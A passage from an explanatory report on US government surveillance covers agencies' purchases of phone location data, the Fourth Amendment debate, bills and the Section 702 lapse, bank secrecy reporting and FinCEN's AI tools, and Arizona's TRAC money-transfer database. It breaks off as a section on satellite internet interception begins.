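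Penlink disputes part of this description. It told Citizen Lab that Webloc contains only locations tied to device identifiers, without the ages, genders and interests that the 2021 documents list. It also said its suppliers obtain users' consent and remove sensitive locations. Citizen Lab could not verify this, and points to a 2025 Penlink document that advertises "demographic insights". If the suppliers do remove clinics, Webloc should not show Ruth's appointment, but it would still show her home and workplace, which are often enough to identify someone.

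Much of the location data that advertisers trade is also wrong, as the industry admits. Citizen Lab argues that this hardly matters for targeted surveillance, because even if 90 per cent of the data is flawed, an agency only needs its target's phone to appear in it. That may be true for analysts following a known phone, but when they search the data for unknown phones at a crime scene, a wrong coordinate could make a suspect of someone who was never there.

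### What agencies have bought

Byron Tau first confirmed in the Wall Street Journal in February 2020 that US agencies were buying phone location data in bulk. Reporters, researchers and members of Congress have since documented many more purchases.

| Buyer | What it bought | When |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | Phone locations | From 2019; it said it stopped using them in late 2023 |
| ICE | Licences for Tangles and Webloc, worth up to $2.3 million | September 2025 to September 2026 |
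| CBP | Phone locations from Venntel | Records released in 2022 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Phone locations, through another agency that it funds | Confirmed in January 2021 |
| Special Operations Command | Locations from a Muslim prayer app and other apps | Reported in 2020 |
| Office of Naval Intelligence | Webloc | 2021 to 2022 |
| Several branches of the military | Access to a database of internet traffic | Reported; dates not public |
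| FBI | Locations derived from internet advertising, for a pilot project | Ended by March 2023 |

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and CBP, has the most troubled record. An internal report it released in 2023 found that ICE and other parts of the department had broken federal law when buying phone data. ICE then said it had stopped, but two years later it bought Webloc. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation into purchases by ICE and other agencies.

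Just Security reports that the prayer app had more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Special Operations Command, which runs the military's elite units, bought its data along with data from other apps that had millions of American users. A phone's presence in the prayer app's data was enough to suggest that its owner was Muslim, whereas location data usually reveals someone's religion only if they visit a place of worship.

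The internet-traffic database grows by more than 100 billion records a day, nearly 190 times as many as the NSA collected under its reformed phone programme in all of 2017. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the database is global and loading one web page can create many records. The type of information matters more than the number of records, because the database reportedly includes some people's browsing history and even the contents of some communications. It could include a record of Ruth's evening visit to the cancer website.

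Officials have been vague about what they buy now. On 18 March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked FBI Director Kash Patel to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel answered, "we do purchase commercially available information", and said the purchases were lawful and had produced valuable intelligence. Wyden took this as an admission, but an FBI spokesperson later denied that Patel had said the bureau was buying Americans' location data, according to FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’* (2026).

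Patel's words fit either interpretation. In 2023 his predecessor told the Senate that the FBI was no longer buying location data from advertising. According to a report that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published in November 2025, the bureau buys no continuous or "real time" locations from phone or internet companies. That finding does not rule out the FBI buying past locations from a broker.

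Wyden asked the DIA's director, Lieutenant General James Adams, a similar question, and Adams would not say whether his agency was still buying such data. Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data* describes a paper the agency sent to Congress in January 2021 about how it handled the data. The DIA received locations from all over the world and put those in the United States in a separate database. Staff could search that database only with approval from the agency's chief lawyer, its oversight office and its senior leaders. The agency had approved searches five times in two and a half years.

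That is far fewer than the thousands of daily searches of San Jose's license plate records, and it suggests that an intelligence agency can hold this data without searching it routinely. But the DIA set this rule for itself, and the figure is nearly six years old.

### Why agencies want the data

Purchased data can give police a lead when they have no others. In 2023, police in Tucson, Arizona, were investigating a series of thefts and burglaries, including the theft of thousands of dollars' worth of cigarettes. Using purchased data, they searched for phones that had been near the crime scenes and found an apartment that the phones' identifiers "kept ending up at after each crime". They also found the suspect's former girlfriend and the bar where he worked.

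A Texas sheriff was looking for the driver of a vehicle suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants. The license plate didn't help, but investigators had found a shop receipt. An analyst used Webloc to find six phones that had been at both the shop and an immigration checkpoint. The sheriff did not say whether anyone was arrested.

Penlink says its customers use its tools to find kidnapped children, fight human and drug trafficking, and identify possible terrorist threats. The data also covers phones abroad, and American courts often have no power over the foreign companies that hold those phones' records. The military and spy agencies therefore have a better case for buying the data than police who could ask a local judge for a warrant.

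Uren (2026), in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, assumes the data is useful and says he would question the FBI's competence if it had learned nothing from it. That seems right, but nobody has published figures on how often these searches solve a case. Some customers barely use Webloc. Dallas police said it was "not widely used" in their department, and an analyst for an Arizona sheriff had used it only a few times.

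Tucson's police bought the tools for sex-trafficking investigations, with money from a state border-security fund. They also used them in the cigarette case and to monitor protests during visits by presidential and vice-presidential candidates. Homeland Security used Tangles in 2020 to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland, Oregon. A leaked Tangles training manual from that year used Black Lives Matter activists as example targets, and another from 2022 explained how to target the people who had protested at the Capitol on 6 January 2021. When the government changes, an agency can use the same software against the other side's protesters.

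### Is a purchase a search?

Agencies interpret *Carpenter* as applying only when police order a company to hand over records, not when a broker sells them willingly. The DIA told Congress in 2021 that it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using commercial data.

A second argument is that the data is effectively public already. The ODNI's outside advisers explained in 2022 that the spy agencies treat phone locations as publicly available because they are "openly for sale to the general public". Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at the March hearing that if anyone else can buy data that would help to find a child molester or a cartel leader, the FBI should buy it too. He compared the purchases to searching rubbish left at the kerb, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1988.

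Critics reply that people know when they are throwing something away, but apps sell their data in secret. Most people lock their phones with a passcode or their face, and Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that these sales undo that protection. He also rejected the comparison between government agencies and other buyers, because a car-rental company can't send armed agents to someone's door.

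Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, compares buying data to the police paying a landlord for a key to someone's flat. Nobody would say that the payment made a warrant unnecessary, so payment alone can't make an unlawful search lawful. But everyone agrees that a tenant keeps a right to privacy against the landlord, while the dispute over purchased data is about whether Ruth kept any such right after she let the app read her location.

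*Chatrie* supports the critics on that point, because the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that whatever people share through normal phone use can be "freely passed on to the government". If police need a warrant to get two hours of someone's location data from Google, it is hard to explain why they should be able to buy three years of it without one.

But *Chatrie* did not involve a purchase, and the opinion's wording can be read to cover purchases or to exclude them. Near the beginning, Justice Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", which a buyer doesn't do. When she stated the Court's conclusion, however, she wrote that they do so "when they access" the person's location log, and buyers do access the data they buy.

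Some of the Court's reasons also apply to purchased data better than others do. A broker's data is as easy to search after the fact as Google's log and can be just as precise, though it usually has more gaps. In one example from the Webloc sales proposal, a man's apps had sent 81 GPS positions in five days, or about 16 a day, far fewer than Google's log would hold. Ruth can't read or edit a broker's file, which weakens both the Court's comparison with a private diary and Justice Gorsuch's property argument.

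The government's best argument is that the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and not private companies. Courts have long let police use evidence that a private person found independently and chose to hand over. A broker that sells its files is more like that person than like Google, which was answering a warrant. But Gorsuch noted that the government also conducts a search when it enlists a private company to search on its behalf. With a tool such as Webloc, a government analyst looks through the data. A court could accept that a broker may sell its data and still hold that the analyst needs a warrant to look up a particular American.

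Resch reports that no court appears to have directly decided the question. One reason may be that defendants don't find out when police have used purchased data. The Texas Observer asked 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers about Tangles, and none could point to a mention of it in court records. An ACLU lawyer concluded that the software was either a huge waste of money or something police were hiding from judges and defendants. If investigators use purchased data only to find a suspect and then gather other evidence for the trial, the defence may never learn there was a search to challenge.

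### The 2024 framework

With no ruling and no statute, the main rules for intelligence agencies are their own. In May 2024 they published a framework for commercially available information, which calls for extra protection when the data is "sensitive". Just Security describes two tests, either of which is enough to make a dataset sensitive:

- It contains a "substantial" volume of personally identifiable information about Americans.
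- It contains more than a "de minimis", or trivial, volume of data on Americans' activities that establish a "pattern of life" over an extended period.

Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset meets either test. The framework doesn't define how much data is "substantial", and it doesn't list phone locations as sensitive, even though the Supreme Court had already protected them in *Carpenter*.

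Suppose an agency buys the locations of every phone near a political rally on one afternoon. The file contains no names, so the agency might decide that it holds little personally identifiable information. It covers only a few hours, so it can't establish a pattern of life over an extended period. The agency could then treat the file as ordinary data, even though the ODNI's advisers warned in 2022 that phone locations could identify every person at a protest. The requirement of an extended period also looks dated since *Chatrie*.

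If an agency decides that its data is sensitive, the framework suggests restricting who can see it, requiring a written reason and approval for its use, and deleting information about Americans. These measures are sensible, and the DIA's approvals show that they can work. But the agency chooses which of them it needs, and the framework does not address language models, which can sometimes identify people after their names have been removed.

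The framework also applies only to intelligence agencies. FedScoop found that law-enforcement agencies had published nothing similar, and that it was unclear in March 2026 whether the framework was still in force.

Uren would let foreign intelligence agencies keep buying location data under written policies and strong independent oversight. He would require the FBI to get a warrant, because it works mainly inside the United States and can arrest the people it watches. This division makes sense, but the data can mix American and foreign locations. The DIA's supplier didn't mark which locations were American, so the agency had to sort them itself. Uren's proposal for foreign intelligence also depends on strong independent oversight, which he doubts the Trump administration wants.

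### Bills in Congress

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred federal agencies, including the military, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up.

In March 2026, members of both parties in both chambers introduced an updated version of the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require a warrant to buy sensitive data about Americans. Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican who opposes the purchases, says agencies are buying data "you would never get a warrant for". In practice, the warrant requirement would end most bulk purchases of Americans' data, because an agency could hardly show probable cause to examine the movements of millions of people.

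It would also end some useful searches. Police in Tucson didn't know whose phone they were looking for, so they could not have named a suspect to a judge. They might have justified a narrow search around several crime scenes, but only if someone already held the data. Congress could instead let agencies buy in bulk and require a warrant for each search that concerns an American. That would preserve more of the data's value, but the government would keep a file of almost everyone's movements, and people would have to trust it not to search that file without a warrant.

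Neither approach would remove the data from the market. In 2024 President Biden restricted bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to hostile countries, and a White House official warned that buyers could use such data to track service members. Laperruque agrees that the whole trade needs limits but sees no reason for the government to keep buying in the meantime.

### The fight over Section 702

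Supporters of a purchase ban have tried to attach it to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a law the government badly wants to keep. Section 702 lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages and calls of foreigners abroad. Agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collect what Americans say to those targets, and the FBI can search that material for a particular American without a warrant.

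Purchases don't depend on Section 702, but Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, argues that both let the government get around the Fourth Amendment and that AI makes this more dangerous. Scott adds that the purchases undermine the USA Freedom Act's ban on bulk collection. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require warrants for purchases and for searches of Americans' messages under Section 702.

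The government's case for Section 702 is much better documented than its case for buying data. Officials say that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI also cut its searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, though the number rose to 7,413 in 2025.

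Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026) reports that the House voted 235 to 191 that month to extend it for three years without requiring a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. The Senate blocked the bill, and Congress extended the law for 45 days instead. On 5 June, a Senate vote to move forward with another extension failed 47 to 52. Free Press' *House Blocks Extension of Section 702 Spying Powers* (2026) reports that 19 House Republicans joined 199 Democrats six days later to block a last attempt. The law lapsed on 12 June.

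These votes are a poor measure of support for a purchase ban. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Fails to Advance Spy Powers Tool Before Leaving DC* (2026) reports that Democrats were demanding that President Trump withdraw his choice for acting director of national intelligence. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes leading Democrats on the intelligence committees trying to renew the law in November, before the new Congress takes office. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and says he has never felt so close to winning them.

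The lapse of Section 702 has changed little so far because a secret court approved a year of collection in March 2026, which lets the agencies continue until 17 March 2027. Some members of Congress want to put the renewal into the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. On 12 November, the EFF and more than 25 other groups objected to this plan and asked Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' data. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal, and no purchase ban had become law.

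In 2025, Montana became the first state to bar its state and local agencies from buying sensitive data, such as precise locations, that they would otherwise need a court's permission to get. The law does not bind federal agencies, so ICE can still buy the locations of phones in Montana.

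## Financial records: bank reports and the money-transfer database

Federal agencies pay brokers for phone locations, but they get many financial records free because the law requires banks to send them. In the 2025 fiscal year, American banks and other businesses filed about 28.7 million reports, none of which needed a judge's approval. A separate database in Arizona holds records of hundreds of millions of money transfers, and police and federal agents across the country can search it.

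### What banks must report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records of their customers' transactions and to report some of them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Casinos, money-transfer firms and others also file reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts about 335,000 filers.

Most of the filings are currency transaction reports. A bank must file one whenever a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks wrong. FinCEN received 21.5 million of these in fiscal 2025, along with 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. A bank files a suspicious activity report when it suspects a transaction involves a crime. It must explain what looked suspicious, and it may not tell the customer about the report.

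Ruth's $46 card payment at the pharmacy would lead to neither report. If she sold her car for $12,000 in cash and deposited the money, the bank would have to report the deposit. If she made two deposits of $6,000 to avoid that report, she would be committing a crime called structuring, and the bank should file a suspicious activity report.

*Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (Anthony, 2026) lists cash sums below the threshold and doubts about where money came from among the most common reasons for suspicious activity reports. Nicholas Anthony, a researcher at the Cato Institute, wants Congress to repeal the whole system. He says 0.04 per cent of the reports are about human trafficking and 0.013 per cent are about terrorism. At the current rate of filing, that would be roughly 1,900 and 600 reports a year.

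Investigators can also prompt a bank to file a report. *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024), a congressional staff report, accuses the FBI of telling banks which people it finds suspicious and encouraging the banks to report them. The FBI could then read the reports without serving a subpoena.

### Why the government needs no warrant

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), one of the two cases behind the third-party doctrine, federal agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an untaxed whiskey distillery. They obtained copies of his cheques and deposit slips from two banks, using subpoenas that an appeals court found defective. Miller objected that the banks had kept the copies only because the Bank Secrecy Act required it. The Supreme Court held that he had shown the originals to the banks in the ordinary course of business, so he could not rely on the defects in the subpoenas.

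The Court had already upheld the cash reports in 1974, partly because $10,000 was then an "abnormally large" sum. Justices Powell and Blackmun, who were in the majority, warned that extending the reporting rules significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions.

Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally requires federal agencies to notify customers before getting their bank records. But the act exempts reports that other laws require, including both kinds described above. The Supreme Court left *Miller* in place when it protected phone locations in *Chatrie*, so any change to the rules for ordinary bank records will probably have to come from Congress.

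### Lower thresholds near the border

The $10,000 threshold dates from 1945, when it was worth about $180,000 in today's money. Congress has never raised it, so inflation has brought transactions of ever smaller real value into the system.

FinCEN can also lower the threshold in a particular area through a geographic targeting order. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses, which cash cheques and transfer money, to report cash transactions above $200 in parts of the southern border region. One small business estimated that it would go from filing nine reports a week to 50,000.

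A federal court in Texas found that the order "likely violates the Fourth Amendment" and compared it to "using a blunderbuss to target a fly". Courts in Texas and California blocked it while the lawsuits continued. That September FinCEN issued a new order with a threshold of $1,000, covering 126 zip codes with 3.2 million residents. FinCEN's director said the reports would help investigators pursue criminal networks, but a few days later could not tell Congress how many criminals the orders had caught.

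FinCEN has since used the same power in Minnesota. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes a January 2026 order that required banks and money transmitters there to report additional information as part of a fraud investigation.

### How software finds suspicious payments

A large bank handles far too many payments for its staff to read, so software picks out payments for them to review. Older software applies fixed rules. For example, it might raise an alert when a customer deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 in cash three times in two weeks, or when most of the money in an account leaves within a day of arriving. An employee then closes the alert or writes a report. These rules are easy to explain to a regulator, but criminals can learn to avoid triggering them. They also flag innocent customers, such as a restaurant owner who deposits about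 $9,000 in cash every weekend.

Machine learning can weigh many details at once. A bank can train a model on past alerts, using its employees' decisions as the right answers, so that the model learns which combinations of amount, timing and type of customer usually led to a report. The model can also compare each business with similar ones, which would help the restaurant owner if nearby restaurants take in as much cash.

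Neither method works well if a criminal splits transactions among many accounts. FinCEN (2026) describes networks that deposit small amounts of cash across many cities and then collect cheques from businesses. If twelve people each deposit $900 and send it to one of three accounts, which forward everything to a building company, no single account looks unusual.

Software can find this pattern by treating accounts as points and payments as lines between them. It first describes each account with numbers, such as how much money arrives and how quickly it leaves. It then adds a summary of the accounts on the other end of each payment, and repeats this step. After two rounds, the building company's description reflects the twelve people as well as the three accounts that connect them to it. A model trained on earlier laundering cases can then give the company a high score, even though its own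 payments look normal.

The same calculation can make innocent people look suspicious because of whom they deal with. A timber merchant that sold wood to the building company might get a higher score too. In some communities, a dozen relatives each pay $900 a month into a shared fund and take turns receiving the whole sum, a pattern of payments that looks a lot like the criminal network's.

False alarms are common partly because money launderers, like the traffickers in the plate-reader example, are rare among the people the software checks. Another reason is that banks seldom find out whether a customer they reported was guilty, so a model trained on their old reports learns what banks tend to report, which may differ from what criminals do. Banks also have good reason to report too much, since they risk a large fine for missing a crime but little for filing an unnecessary report.

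Ari Redbord, a former federal prosecutor, told Congress that FinCEN estimates law enforcement acts on about 2 per cent of suspicious activity reports (TRM Labs, *TRM's Ari Redbord Testifies Before the House Committee on Financial Services*, 2026). Some of the other 98 per cent may be good reports that investigators lacked the time to pursue.

Redbord now works for TRM Labs, which sells AI tools for tracing money. An investigator can enter a phone number or company name, and the software searches many databases and maps the connected people, companies and payments. Redbord says this reduces weeks of work to minutes. That is plausible, but the testimony gives no error rate, and checking the map may still take weeks.

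A single bank can see only its own part of a network. In June 2026 FinCEN issued guidance that lets banks share information about suspected fraud with each other before identifying any stolen money. More than 7,200 institutions had registered for such sharing by fiscal 2025, but only about 1.4 per cent of suspicious activity reports mentioned it.

### What AI the Treasury uses

FinCEN had 259 full-time staff in fiscal 2025. At ten minutes per suspicious activity report, reading all 4.8 million would take about 400 people a full year. Some defenders of the system have argued that the reports intrude less on privacy than they seem to, because the government cannot review them all. Anthony (2026) points out in *Questions for the Record* that language models weaken this defence.

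FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, its budget request for fiscal 2027, describes two AI tools. The first, FinChat, would let FinCEN staff ask questions and get answers drawn from the reports and other sources. FinCEN aimed to release it between April and June 2026. The second is an AI search of the written part of suspicious activity reports, which FinCEN planned to give outside users between July and September.

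This second tool would search by meaning. An investigator looking for elderly customers under someone else's control could find a report about "a man who waited by the door while she withdrew the money", even if the report never used the word "control". That could help find fraud victims. It would also make it much easier to search the reports for a type of person, such as customers whose bank doubted their immigration status.

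FinCEN also asked for $6 million and four more staff to expand its use of AI. The document describes plans but gives no results, and FinCEN said it would assess how well the tools work after introducing them. The Treasury Department's *Treasury AI Strategy* makes an internal council responsible for an inventory of all the department's uses of AI.

Many officials could run such a search. Officials at 464 federal, state and local agencies have access to FinCEN's search tool, which they used 2.5 million times in fiscal 2025. Some federal agencies have also connected the data to their own systems and searched it another 61 million times.

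### The money-transfer database

Arizona's database began with a dispute over a subpoena. In 2006 the state's attorney general demanded three years of Western Union's records on every transfer of $300 or more from anywhere in the world to the Mexican state of Sonora. Western Union refused, and a state appeals court ruled in 2007 that the demand was far too broad.

The attorney general then sued Western Union under a money-laundering law. In a 2010 settlement, the company agreed to provide records of every transfer above $500 to or from Arizona, California, New Mexico, Texas or Mexico. These were far more records than the state had sought in the demand the court rejected. A second settlement in 2014 created a nonprofit, the Transaction Record Analysis Center (TRAC), to hold the records and let police search them.

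Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, and Max Behrman traced the history of TRAC, the money-transfer database, in a 2023 article for NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers. By early 2021 TRAC had over 145 million records from 28 companies and had given 12,000 people at 600 agencies access to them. These users could look up one person or analyse all the transfers in an area without a warrant or subpoena.

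Western Union's second settlement expired in 2019, and the company apparently would not continue voluntarily. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the branch of ICE that investigates crime, then demanded the records under a customs law meant for investigating imported goods. HSI stopped when Senator Ron Wyden asked about the practice. Arizona's attorney general has also sent other companies subpoenas that cover transfers their customers have not yet made. These subpoenas rely on the same state law that the court had said did not authorise the 2006 demand.

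TRAC collects records in bulk, as the NSA's phone-records programme did. Wessler and Behrman argue that *Miller* shouldn't cover this, because that case concerned one suspect's cheques and statements. But in the only published ruling they found, from 2019, a federal judge in Montana applied the third-party doctrine to a defendant's transfers. Prosecutors had at first disclosed only an ordinary subpoena for his records. After he challenged the evidence, they revealed that investigators had already searched TRAC, so other defendants may never have learned of such searches.

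The database also covers some people much more thoroughly than others. Ruth, who has a bank account and pays by card, may never appear in it. An immigrant who sends $600 a month to a parent in Mexico would appear twelve times a year, often with an address.

#### Two immigration arrests

TRAC's rules limited searches to money-laundering investigations. Users had to choose the crime behind each search from a drop-down menu, which until 2025 included the option "something else". The Intercept's *Many ICE Agents Lose Ability to Spy on Immigrants’ Payments to Family* describes two arrests that apparently resulted from searches of the database that year.

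In Hawaii, a Homeland Security Investigations agent used records of 11 payments sent to Mexico since 2021 to find the sender, a Mexican man named Gregorio Cordova Murrieta. Cordova Murrieta had no criminal record, and prosecutors charged him only with returning to the United States after deportation. He spent 76 days in detention before a judge sentenced him to time served, and he remained in custody awaiting deportation.

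In January 2025, a woman in El Paso whom The Intercept calls Monica received less than $2,000 from her family through Western Union and gave the company her address. Her visa had expired in 2016. An HSI agent found the transfer in June and helped arrest her on 2 July. The agent's report mentions database searches without naming the database, but he was on a 2018 list of TRAC users.

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, had defended TRAC for years. In April 2025 her office said the data did not reveal anyone's immigration status. That was true, but agents who already believed someone was in the country illegally could use the database to find out where that person lived.

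In late June, Mayes ended database access for ICE's deportation officers and removed the "something else" option, requiring users to choose a specific racketeering offence. But HSI kept its access, even though its agents had made both of the known arrests and the government had by then moved thousands of them to deportation work. The new menu might make an honest agent reconsider a search, but it can't stop an agent from falsely selecting money laundering, just as a police officer can type a false reason into Flock's search box. Wessler told The Intercept that Arizona should at least require a warrant or similar legal process for each search, and preferably close the database. The database held nearly 340 million records by July 2024.

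### Do bank reports help to solve crimes?

Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues that the system produces almost nothing for its cost. The 275 investigations are an estimate for one agency, the criminal branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. FinCEN reported that 11.7 per cent of the branch's new investigations in fiscal 2025 began with a Bank Secrecy Act report, and that 89.3 per cent of those began with a suspicious activity report. It didn't publish the total number of investigations. Anthony estimated 2,631 from earlier years, which gives

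2,631 × 0.117 × 0.893 ≈ 275.

The figure therefore leaves out about 33 IRS cases that began with other reports and, much more importantly, every case at the FBI, Homeland Security and the hundreds of other agencies that use the data. The comparison with 28.7 million reports is also harsh, since most of those record large cash transactions rather than suspected crimes. Even counting only suspicious activity reports, there were about 17,000 for each of the 275 investigations, which is a low yield for the IRS alone.

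FinCEN's own measures look much better, but they count something different.

| Measure, fiscal 2025 | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IRS investigations whose main subject appeared in a report | 88.6% | Whether the report mattered to the case |
| FBI arrests "tied to" reports | 5,957 | Whether the report came before the investigation |
| Active FBI terrorism investigations linked to reports | 15.1% | Whether the link helped |
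| Surveyed users who used the data to open an investigation or examination | 86% | How often they did so |

Two-thirds of the people the IRS began investigating had a cash report on file. Many may have run cash-heavy businesses such as restaurants or shops, so having a report on file is only weak evidence that the report was useful. About 1,400 people answered the survey, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

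Investigators seem to want the data. The IRS branch searched it in 94 per cent of its cases. The reports can reveal an account or business partner that investigators didn't know about. Anthony describes a more modest use, quoting a former FinCEN director who recalled the FBI saying that the reports were a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

Anthony asks why investigators can't get a warrant if the reports mainly help with cases that are already open. One answer is that they may not know which bank to ask, or may not yet have enough evidence for a warrant. FinCEN can already help them find the bank. Investigators who reasonably suspect someone of terrorism or money laundering can have FinCEN ask thousands of institutions whether they hold that person's accounts. In fiscal 2025 it made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and received 64,259 positive responses. This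 process starts with a suspect and doesn't require banks to report everyone else.

It could not replace the suspicious activity reports that reveal a crime nobody has noticed. Those are the strongest argument for requiring such reports, but FinCEN has not published how many there are across all agencies. Anthony says a 2020 law required the government to report such figures and that the figures are now five years late. The case for cash reports is weaker. Representative John Rose cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that law enforcement accessed only about 5.4 per cent of them between 2014 and 2023.

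The government accepts part of the criticism. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that regulators should generally punish a bank for how it runs its programme only if the failures are significant or systemic. That should give banks less reason to file reports just to protect themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said when announcing the proposal that Washington had for too long measured success "by the volume of paperwork", according to FinCEN.

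### Immigration status and the May 2026 order

While FinCEN was trying to reduce unnecessary reports, President Trump gave banks a new subject to report on. An executive order of 19 May 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026), concerns immigrants without permission to work, and their employers. It told the Treasury to do three things:

- Publish warning signs of related financial crime within 60 days.
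- Propose stronger checks on customers within 90 days, including when banks may ask about immigration status.
- Consider stricter identification rules within 180 days, taking account of the risks of identity cards issued by foreign consulates.

The text of the executive order asks for warning signs of payroll tax evasion, hidden ownership, forced labour and similar schemes. Anthony's *Financial Surveillance Is Expanding Before Our Eyes* (2026) describes it more broadly, as telling banks to report people they suspect of being in the country illegally. The order does not require banks to check every customer's citizenship, as Cooley's *White House Issues Executive Orders Targeting Financial System Integrity, Fintech Innovation* (2026) notes.

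But one of the order's categories of suspicious activity comes close to what Anthony describes. It covers people without verified legal status who open an account or borrow money using an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN). The IRS issues these numbers to people who must pay tax but can't get a Social Security number. Many unauthorised immigrants use them to pay taxes, as do some foreigners who are in the country legally.

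FinCEN and the bank regulators published their advisory on 5 June. It describes employers who pay workers off the books through shell companies, and workers who use stolen Social Security numbers. These can be serious crimes with victims. Banks reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity linked to one type of payroll scheme in 2025. The advisory contains 18 warning signs, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Issues Advisory on Employment of Non-Work Authorized Populations* (2026).

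According to Debevoise's *Advisory on Financial Crime Risks Posed by “Non-Work Authorized Populations”* (2026), the advisory leaves existing identification rules unchanged but encourages banks to consider ITIN use, along with other factors, when judging a customer's risk. IBAT, a Texas bankers' association, objects in *Executive Order Targeting “Non-Work Authorized Individuals”* that this conflicts with regulators' long-standing view that no category of customer is uniformly risky. It adds that banks that follow the advice when lending could break fair-lending law.

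Some of the patterns in the order also fit innocent people. One is repeated cash withdrawals that coincide with paydays and fall below the reporting threshold. If Ruth took out $800 every second Friday to pay a carer for her father, her account would match. A sensible bank employee would probably close the alert, but might hesitate if the carer's account used an ITIN.

FinCEN asked banks to put a standard code in every report that relies on the advisory. The code helps investigators who study payroll fraud. It also lets anyone with access to the database retrieve all these reports with one search, and the reports are likely to name many immigrants. TRAC's managers also said that their data was only for money-laundering cases.

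### The bill to require warrants

Representative Rose's *Bank Privacy Reform Act* (2025) would require federal agencies to get a search warrant for a customer's bank records. Banks would still have to keep the records. The bill would abolish currency transaction reports and the power to issue targeting orders.

The bill's effect on suspicious activity reports is less clear. Rose has presented it as ending reports that banks must make without a warrant, but its text does not repeal the provision that requires suspicious activity reports. It does delete the exception in the 1978 privacy act for reports required by other laws, so courts might have to decide whether banks must still file them. Banks could still voluntarily report a suspected crime to the government.

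A warrant requirement would make the early stages of an investigation harder. Investigators often follow money through several accounts before they can show probable cause against anyone, and they would need a warrant for each bank. Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by starting with the cash reports, which investigators seldom read, and raising their $10,000 threshold in line with inflation. Anthony considers that the minimum Congress should do.

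The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 533 (119th) Bill Overview*. *Lee Introduces the Saving Privacy Act for 119th Congress* (2025), from Senator Mike Lee's office, describes a related proposal by Republican senators. Rose's bill would not close TRAC. The privacy act it amends restricts federal agencies seeking records from banks and similar lenders, so Arizona could still collect records from money-transfer companies and let federal agents search them.

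## Satellite internet: unencrypted traffic, tracked terminals and customer data

Satellite internet connects people who can't use cables or phone masts, such as ship crews, airline passengers and people whose government has cut off the local network. A satellite's signal comes down over a wide area, so strangers can receive it too. Encryption can stop them from reading it, but many organisations have left it switched off. Even an encrypted connection doesn't hide a customer whose phone sends its location to advertisers, and companies now offer governments tools that appear to use that data to find Starlink users.

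### How the signal travels

A satellite internet customer has a terminal, which is a dish connected to a modem. The terminal exchanges radio signals with a satellite, which relays them to and from a ground station connected to the internet. Suppose Ruth opens a website in her cabin on a cruise ship. Her request goes from the ship's terminal up to the satellite and down to the ground station, and the page returns by the same route.

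Older systems mostly use geostationary satellites, which orbit about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. A satellite at that height takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays over the same spot and a dish on a house never has to move. SpaceX's Starlink uses more than 8,000 satellites about 550 kilometres up. They cross the sky in minutes, so the terminal keeps switching from one to the next.

The higher a satellite is, the more people can pick up its signal. If R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres, then a satellite at height h is above the horizon for this share of the Earth's surface:

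h / (2 × (R + h))

That gives about 42 per cent for a geostationary satellite and 4 per cent for a Starlink one. Operators usually aim their beams at smaller areas than this, and Starlink's beams are much narrower. But a single geostationary signal can cover up to 40 per cent of the Earth's surface, according to *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025).

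Someone with a dish is only one of the people who might learn what Ruth does online.

| Observer | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite internet company | The customer's account, the terminal's location, the addresses it connects to, times and amounts of data | Pages and messages that a website or app has encrypted |
| Stranger with a dish, on an unencrypted geostationary link | Whatever the satellite sends to customers, except what a website or app has encrypted | What the customers send back |
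| Buyer of advertising data | The phone's network address, model and current app, often with its location and advertising identifier | Private messages and most of what the person reads |

### A television dish in San Diego

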